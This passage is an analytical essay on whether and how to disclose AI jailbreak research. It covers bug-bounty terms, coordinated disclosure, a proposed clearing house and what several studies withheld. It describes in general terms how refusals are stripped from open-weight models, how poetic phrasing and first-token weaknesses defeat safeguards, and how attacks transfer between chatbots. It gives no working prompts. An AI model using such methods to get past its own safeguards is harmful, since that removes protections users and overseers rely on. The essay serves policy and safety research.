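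Supporters of publication can reply that the developer created this risk when it released the parameters, and that people deciding on the next release need to know how easily safeguards can be removed. Withholding one method also achieves little if others are already available. Arditi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that removing refusals from a large open model would cost less than $5, and tools have since made this easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that the process had been very complicated a year earlier but that "now you can just do it from your phone".

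Attacks can also transfer between models. According to the same article, researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests in poetic language. If one developer fixes such a flaw and the researcher then publishes, users of the other 30 systems are still exposed. Researchers could warn every affected developer before publishing, but a researcher bound by one company's confidentiality terms may not be free to do that, and a developer whose system nobody tested would get no warning.

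Some flaws affect a whole class of systems because of how developers build them. Fixing such flaws may require new training methods, which could take months or years, so a short delay before publication does not help. But these flaws also need the most research. Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. Attackers could learn from this where models were weak, and the finding also led to training that made several attacks much less effective. If the researchers had told only one developer, others would have had less chance to test and improve the fix.

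Publishing a working method lowers the skill an attacker needs. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish scientific insights, which help readers skilled enough to write the code themselves, from finished code, which helps people who could not. This suggests publishing the explanation and keeping the code private.

Publishing a jailbreak method without its code may now offer less protection. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable attacks. The system makes testing more consistent but, according to the paper's impact statement, may also lower the barrier to misuse. If software can rebuild an attack from its description, leaving out the code delays an attacker only a little. A researcher who wants to withhold the method would also have to leave out the details that make it work.

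Researchers who recognise the risk of misuse do not always plan for it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of papers on AI agents for offensive hacking, found that 57% acknowledged that others could misuse the work, while 15% reported specific countermeasures. Some researchers may have withheld their code for safety without saying so.

Biologists face the same choice with higher stakes. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recommend anticipating hazards before the work begins, considering how much the new information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises taking as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard when demonstrating a flaw. Jailbreak researchers could apply this by showing that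 a jailbreak works on harmless questions the model has learned to refuse, without collecting real weapon instructions.

### Why AI may differ from software

Many arguments for publishing AI research come from software security, where disclosure has a good record. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosure often works there because a programmer can usually fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute the fix easily. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret does little good.

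Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Research on dangerous viruses can help attackers long before anyone has a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research is often more like these cases than like software, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research.

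They were writing mainly about research that creates new abilities, such as text generators, so their conclusion does not apply directly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a hosted service is closer to a software flaw, because one company controls the service and can change it for everybody at once. But the fix is often less complete than a software patch, as AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 Sol suggest, and it may also block harmless requests, as Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 did. A jailbreak of a downloaded model is more like the master key, because the flaw remains as long as people keep the old copies.

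Even in software, disclosure may be losing some of its advantages. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) list three conditions for coordinated disclosure to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the company must fix it before attackers find it themselves, and users must install the fix before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI agents make all three conditions harder to meet, because they find flaws cheaply and turn published fixes into attacks within hours.

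The last condition matters less for a hosted chatbot, where users have nothing to install. But if a developer announces what it has fixed, attackers can try the same attack on other companies' models.

### When one researcher can decide for everyone

Several teams may find the same jailbreak independently, and any one of them can make it public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each member of a group can act alone, the action is taken too often, even if everyone means well. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the team that publishes is likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm.

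Suppose that ten teams have the same jailbreak and that publishing it would do net harm, with a value of −1 on some scale. Each team estimates this value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Each team has about a 16% chance of making that mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1 - 0.841^{10} \approx 0.82$$

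If the teams averaged their estimates and followed the result, the chance would fall below one in 1,000. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. The EA Forum's entry on the curse suggests following this principle by deciding as a group, talking to others before acting, or deferring to what they believe.

Caution can go wrong in the same way. If publication would do good, with a value of +1, and each of the ten teams had a veto, they would all agree to publish only 18% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who exposed wrongdoing or defended unpopular truths often acted against the wishes of those around them.

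The calculation also leaves out some features of real research. Teams that have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their estimates helps less than in the example. Teams may not know about each other. They also gain credit by publishing, which could bias them towards thinking publication is safe. A group made up mostly of developers might be biased the other way, since developers have reasons to keep embarrassing flaws quiet.

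Unlike publishing, waiting lets a team change its mind later. A researcher who is unsure can therefore consult a few people with no stake in the result and set a date for a final decision. The delay does little harm unless attackers are already using the flaw.

### Publishing elicitation methods

Publishing elicitation research raises a different problem from publishing jailbreaks, because it leaves the developer with nothing to fix. A developer can try to repair the safeguard that a jailbreak defeats, but a better scaffold or training recipe makes the model more useful, and the developer may well want to build it into its product.

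Publishing these methods makes capability tests more reliable. Evaluators can adopt the best scaffold available, and outsiders can judge how hard a developer tried before it reported that a model had failed. Naptime's published results, for example, showed that an earlier test had badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo. But anyone who copied the scaffold's design could also use it to make the model better at finding software flaws.

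Landolt and colleagues offer a way to think about this, although their model concerns the release of new AI systems and not scaffolds. In their game, a defender and an attacker race over the same software flaw. The attacker has to find it and build an exploit. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine more weeks to install it. If each step $i$ succeeds with probability $\kappa_i$ per week, the expected time to finish all the steps is

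$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\kappa_i}$$

By their estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks and the defender about 10. With only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about 12 weeks, and the defender usually ships first.

Giving both sides a better model did not help the defender much in this game. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the game's scale, while the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks before the attacker brought the frequency back to 0.27. In the game, early access for defenders worked better than either releasing the model immediately or withholding it from everyone. In real life, Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before Anthropic released the model more widely.

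The numbers are rough because Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the success rates from benchmark results. They also caution that the model can identify a good strategy but not exactly how long to delay. Still, the comparison suggests that a scaffold for finding software flaws should go first to people who maintain important software. That works only if someone can tell defenders from attackers and the early users don't leak the scaffold.

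In biology, a head start may be less useful to defenders. A better scaffold for troubleshooting virus experiments might help an attacker within weeks, while developing a vaccine could take years. It may be better to share such a scaffold only with evaluators and publish the score it achieved.

Publishing tests also lets developers train on them, which can make the results misleading. Maple and colleagues cite a finding that most public benchmarks lose their value almost immediately. A model trained on published jailbreaks may look better protected than it is, which is dangerous, whereas one trained on published questions about hacking may look more capable than it is, which is usually the safer error. But a developer could also train a model to fail those particular questions while leaving the underlying ability in place. Publishing a few sample questions and keeping the rest private avoids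 most of these problems, but makes the results harder for others to check.

### Evidence of real misuse

The dispute would be easier to settle if anyone knew how often criminals or armed groups use published techniques. There is evidence that they use AI and some evidence that they use jailbreaks, but almost none about where they learned the jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Boko Haram, the Islamist armed group based in Nigeria, is reported to be training members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. They also say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Both claims are second-hand. They do not say whether the techniques came from published research, online forums or the users' own experiments, or whether the models gave the users anything they could not have found elsewhere.

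The New York Times article reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in attempts to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. This is better evidence of misuse because Anthropic discovered the activity by monitoring its service, but the article does not say how the hackers got past Claude's safeguards. It also reports that some people keep new jailbreaks secret so that developers won't fix them before they can be used. If so, attackers have techniques beyond the published ones.

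The cases that become known are also a biased sample. Developers can detect misuse on their own services, but someone who runs a modified open model at home leaves them no records. An attacker who copies a technique from a paper has no reason to say so. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that publication is harmless, and those cases do not show that it causes harm. Developers could learn more by checking whether attempts to use a technique increase after a paper describes it, but even a clear increase might come from curious readers and other researchers.

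### Three imagined findings

Suppose a researcher discovers a statistical regularity, such as how a common attack's success rate rises with the number of attempts. Developers can use it to decide how many failed requests to allow before suspending an account. Attackers learn that repeated attempts help, but most would have guessed that, and the regularity gives an unskilled person nothing to copy. The researcher should publish it with enough data for others to check it, and can leave out the prompts. The researcher should take more care if the data also show which product fails first.

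If a researcher has a working universal jailbreak for a hosted chatbot, there is a good case for reporting it privately to the developer and briefly delaying publication, because anyone could copy the jailbreak and the developer can probably fix it. Before publishing, the researcher should also test whether it works on other companies' models, since one developer's fix does not protect them.

The two sides disagree most when the developer does nothing about a jailbreak. Attackers then have more time to find it, and customers keep relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. But posting the jailbreak would hand it to everyone who had not found it. It would be better to announce that the jailbreak exists and how severe it is, and to let an independent expert or a government institute confirm it. If that fails too, publishing the method might be defensible for a jailbreak that mainly produces insults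 or pirated text. For one that gives real help with biological weapons, it is very hard to see how the added pressure on the developer from publishing could be worth the risk.

In the last case, the researcher finds a cheap way to strip the refusals from an open-weight model. No fix can reach the copies that people have already downloaded, so waiting 90 days before publishing achieves nothing. Whether to publish depends on what the method adds to existing ones. If it only cuts the cost of a known procedure from $5 to $4, publishing it changes little, because anyone who wants an unrestricted version of that model can already make one. If the model has dangerous abilities and the method defeats a new defence that had withstood every known attack, publishing it could give many people help they could not otherwise get.

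Other developers need to know that a defence has failed before they rely on it. Researchers can report how much the attack cost, what share of refusals it removed and how much ability the model kept, and let a few trusted teams reproduce the result privately. This information is most useful before a model is released, while its developer can still decide to withhold the parameters.

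## How findings are reported and disclosed

A researcher working alone might find a technique that gets two companies' chatbots to answer most of the biology questions they should refuse. Before she asks the companies to fix the flaw and later publishes her finding, she has to learn whether she was allowed to test at all, whom to tell, who will judge how serious the finding is, how long she must keep it private and how much of it she may publish. Custom settles most of these questions in ordinary software security, but for jailbreaks the answers depend on the company and the type of harm.

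### Permission to test

A researcher may break a developer's rules before she has anything to report, because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. Monitoring systems also have little to distinguish her from a real attacker, so she could lose her account before she finishes her tests.

Software companies often deal with this problem through a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws and report them in good faith. Anthropic makes this promise in its general bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Under its May 2026 rules, researchers must do no more than is needed to prove that a flaw exists and must not make threats or demand payment as a condition of reporting it. Anthropic alone decides whether they acted in good faith.

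Anthropic's bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The company lists jailbreaks as out of scope and asks people to email them to a separate address. The rules leave it unclear whether people who do so have the same legal protection as those who report under the bounty.

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers protect good-faith safety research by promising not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts may matter more from day to day, because a company can suspend an account automatically and with almost no effort. But attackers would claim to be researchers if the claim alone protected them, so developers need some way to check it.

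Anthropic vets researchers before admitting them to its biology bounty. Those it accepts get free access to a version of its latest model with the current classifiers, for authorised testing only. The bounty therefore gives them permission to test as well as a place to report, but a researcher who makes a discovery before applying does not have that permission.

### Where to send a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both have a biology programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of its programme. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its programme, until then limited to GPT-5.5, would become permanent and pay twice as much. Anthropic also opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the government forced the model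 offline in June.

| Channel | Who can report | What the researcher may make public | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | That the programme exists and that they take part in it | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | In the GPT-5.5 round, no prompts, answers, findings or communications | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, less for a partial one |
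| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber | Anyone | The findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic | None |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Nobody, because their flaw-reporting programmes, where they exist, exclude jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms of the Fable 5 channel and add that researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. They think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because the suspension put it under outside pressure to show that it handled reports well. That is plausible, but the subjects also differ. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people install the fix, while instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous. This could justify tighter limits on what a researcher publishes about biology, but it doesn't explain why only accepted applicants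 can use the biology programme.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the researcher has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons if the companies reject her application or she refuses to sign. Their claim is slightly too strong for Anthropic, which gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. But Anthropic's promise to acknowledge reports within three working days appears in its rules for ordinary security flaws, and she can't be sure it applies to her report.

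Google says it does not want a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. When they tried the tools, they found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. A form for reporting unlawful content comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe the method, so Google would not learn the technique, which could produce hundreds more bad answers.

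The evidence partly supports both sides. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique within weeks, while AISI found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, so a developer can stop one technique quickly but needs longer to fix the general weakness. Google therefore has reason not to promise a quick fix, but it can still accept a description of the method and confirm that someone has read it.

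SpaceXAI tells researchers to email model problems to its safety address, but when Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak there, he got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a record that a company knew about a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. This shows that developers worry about liability, but it doesn't show that any of them ignored a report because of it.

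### Who grades the finding

In both biology programmes, the company that built the safeguard decides how badly it failed. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are, and makes the final decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* set a simpler target, a single prompt that got answers to all five of its test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Awards for anything less were at OpenAI's discretion.

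Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to play down a jailbreak, and that one company may treat a jailbreak as critical while another barely notices it. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. He reports that even with those contacts, the companies dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

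The researcher knows that the chatbot answered, but without training in biology she usually can't tell whether the answers would work, and a jailbreak can lower their quality. The two authors therefore want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to count the case in published statistics. Regularly overruling the experts would then damage the company's reputation.

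A public rubric for biology could guide an attacker by listing the details that make an answer dangerous. The developer could publish the general severity levels and keep the answer keys private. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's draft scale and the Frontier Model Forum's framework already offer a shared starting point.

### Confidentiality and waiting

Developers have good reasons to ask for some secrecy. A working prompt is dangerous until they fix the flaw, and the answers it produced may stay dangerous afterwards. If the test questions leaked, applicants could prepare for those questions alone, and details of the classifiers would help people attack them. Anthropic has also argued that without a legitimate and well-paid way to report jailbreaks, someone might sell one on the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements reduce a serious risk.

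Critics say the agreements with participants cover too much and last too long. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed, but it can use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round, the agreement covered all findings, and critics on the forum Hacker News objected that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. A researcher whose submission was rejected could receive no reward and still be barred from warning anyone about the finding.

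Withholding the prompt still makes sense after a fix, because a slightly changed version may get around the fix, or the same prompt may work on another company's model. But the risk to other companies is also a reason to let the researcher warn them, which the biology agreements do not clearly allow. In the example, her technique affects two companies, and signing an agreement with the first could stop her from telling the second.

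Under coordinated disclosure, the older custom in software security, researchers withhold their findings from the public only during an embargo, which usually lasts a few months, and they may still tell other affected parties privately in that time. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid.

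Anthropic's general bug bounty is closer to the older custom. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish and will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to others. But researchers may not reveal that a flaw even exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, so the company decides when researchers can disclose.

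Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow a general account after the fix or after a reasonable period. They would also make exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They want programmes that run all year and cover many kinds of harm. The two biology programmes already accept reports all year, so the remaining gap is mostly the subjects and companies without a programme.

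### CERT/CC and a clearing house for jailbreaks

Many software flaws affect more than one company, because companies build on the same code. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has handled such cases since 1988. A researcher sends it one report, and its staff contact the affected companies, help them coordinate their fixes and arrange an embargo, and publish an advisory once the fixes are out. Because CERT/CC holds the report, no single company can suppress it indefinitely.

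In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. It gives researchers a single place to submit reports but cannot require companies to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

Longpre and colleagues proposed something similar in 2025. They called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further, proposing an independent organisation to do most of the work now left to developers. It would check who researchers are, grade their findings against a common rubric with the help of specialists, and notify governments and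 all affected developers at the same time. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish under their own names and pay them from a fund that developers finance. It would also publish how often each model was jailbroken, how severely, and how long the fixes took.

A clearing house would find jailbreaks harder to coordinate than software flaws. With software, its staff can often tell who is affected by checking which products contain the faulty code. Two chatbots may share a weakness without sharing any code, so someone has to try the jailbreak on each one, which requires each developer's permission. The clearing house would need a standing right to test, or the researcher would face the same legal uncertainty with every developer.

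The other difficulty is giving developers a deadline. A software company has a reason to hurry because it knows the flaw will become public when the embargo ends. An AI developer knows that a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be too dangerous to publish, so it lacks that reason. The clearing house could announce the unfixed flaw without revealing the method, but a company that cares little about its reputation could ignore that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that such a body could provide a basis for mandatory deadlines, which governments would have to set.

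The clearing house would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, and anyone who stole it could attack many products at once. The clearing house could limit the damage by deleting prompts after developers fix the weaknesses they exploit, though researchers would then lose material for later studies.

### Why an embargo fits open weights badly

An embargo works well for a hosted chatbot because the developer's fix reaches every user at once, so the researcher's technique should no longer work on the chatbot by the time she publishes.

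Ordinary software that people install themselves is a harder case, but an embargo still helps because the people with vulnerable copies are potential victims and have a reason to install the fix. An attacker who has downloaded a vulnerable model, however, has good reason to keep that version.

A short delay can still be useful. Companies that serve an open-weight model to customers can add their own filters, but they need time to do so. A developer about to release a similar model could test it against the technique first. The right length for the delay depends on how much time these companies and developers need.

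MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark covers eight models, all with downloadable weights. Before publishing, Maple and colleagues circulated their preliminary results and disclosure plan to working-group members and outside experts. Developers could refuse publication only if their licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

### What papers leave out

Researchers who are free to publish still have to decide what to include, and three other studies made different choices. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents attack and repair software, some of it with real, unpatched flaws. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, used one language model to attack three commercial ones in conversations of up to ten rounds. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained a small model to persuade AI assistants to use their tools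 in forbidden ways.

| Study | Withheld | What outsiders can still do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Attacks, prompts, code and the judges' exact settings | Examine the scoring rules and error rates | Rerun the benchmark |
| Heldt and colleagues | Target programs, exploit instructions, patches and agents' logs | Recalculate the tables from anonymised results | Rerun the attacks, or check individual gradings |
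| Owiredu-Ashley | Attack prompts and two of the five harmful goals | Rerun the software with new attacks | Repeat the attacks that succeeded |
| Nellessen and Kachman | Successful attack texts against commercial models | Read full transcripts for open-weight models | Check the commercial results line by line |

Readers can use released data to recalculate a paper's results, but they may need more to check the judgements behind them. Heldt and colleagues report that the attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds in which a defending agent changed the code, and anyone can confirm that count from the released data. But an attacker also won if the repair broke the program, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. An outsider would need the patches and logs to find out how many of the 115 wins came from attacks that got past a working repair. Heldt and colleagues offer controlled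 access to researchers who ask. Another reason for secrecy is that future models could learn from published solutions.

The restriction is a bigger problem for Owiredu-Ashley's study because the study is so small. It had 15 conversations, one for each combination of model and goal, and four ended in a jailbreak. Without the prompts, nobody can repeat those four to find out whether they were luck, though Owiredu-Ashley offers the full material to researchers on request. Withholding it also has limited safety benefit, because the release includes the attacking model, which a reader with enough computing power can use to write new prompts of the same kind.

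Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the three companies, reasoning that the successful approaches were already well known and exposed no new technical flaw. But the companies may not have known that those approaches worked on their current models, and a private email would have taken little effort.

Nellessen and Kachman publish their transcripts for open-weight models, even though no fix can reach existing copies, and withhold the attack texts for commercial models, which can be fixed. This seems reasonable given what readers would gain, since people who download a model can already remove its refusals easily, while a text that works on a commercial service could be used the same day. Nellessen and Kachman say they will also release the trained attacker, but only after communicating with the model providers. The attacker was trained against an open model, yet it succeeded on 56% of hard test tasks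 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training, so anyone who runs it may be able to regenerate much of what the paper leaves out. For the commercial models, notifying providers first therefore probably protects users more than withholding the texts does.

Maple and colleagues withhold the most and have the most elaborate procedure for deciding what to publish. For each kind of harm, they considered how severe and reversible it would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. They did not automatically apply the strictest treatment to the most disturbing subject, child sexual exploitation. They expect to publish model-by-model results on it in a later version, because child-safety experts told them the results would help organisations that respond to such exploitation.

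They will do so only when they can attach a margin of error, as one of MLCommons' member organisations suggested. The current version has just 24 basic requests for each kind of harm, which the attacks transform repeatedly, and its automatic judges answer only yes or no. A margin calculated from those answers would account for the small sample but not for the judges' mistakes.

An MLCommons member organisation that was allowed to inspect the withheld records had reviewed the attack code by the time of publication. That is better than asking readers to trust the benchmark's makers alone, but the withheld results would be much more credible if a reviewer from outside MLCommons were allowed to rerun the tests and publish any disagreement.
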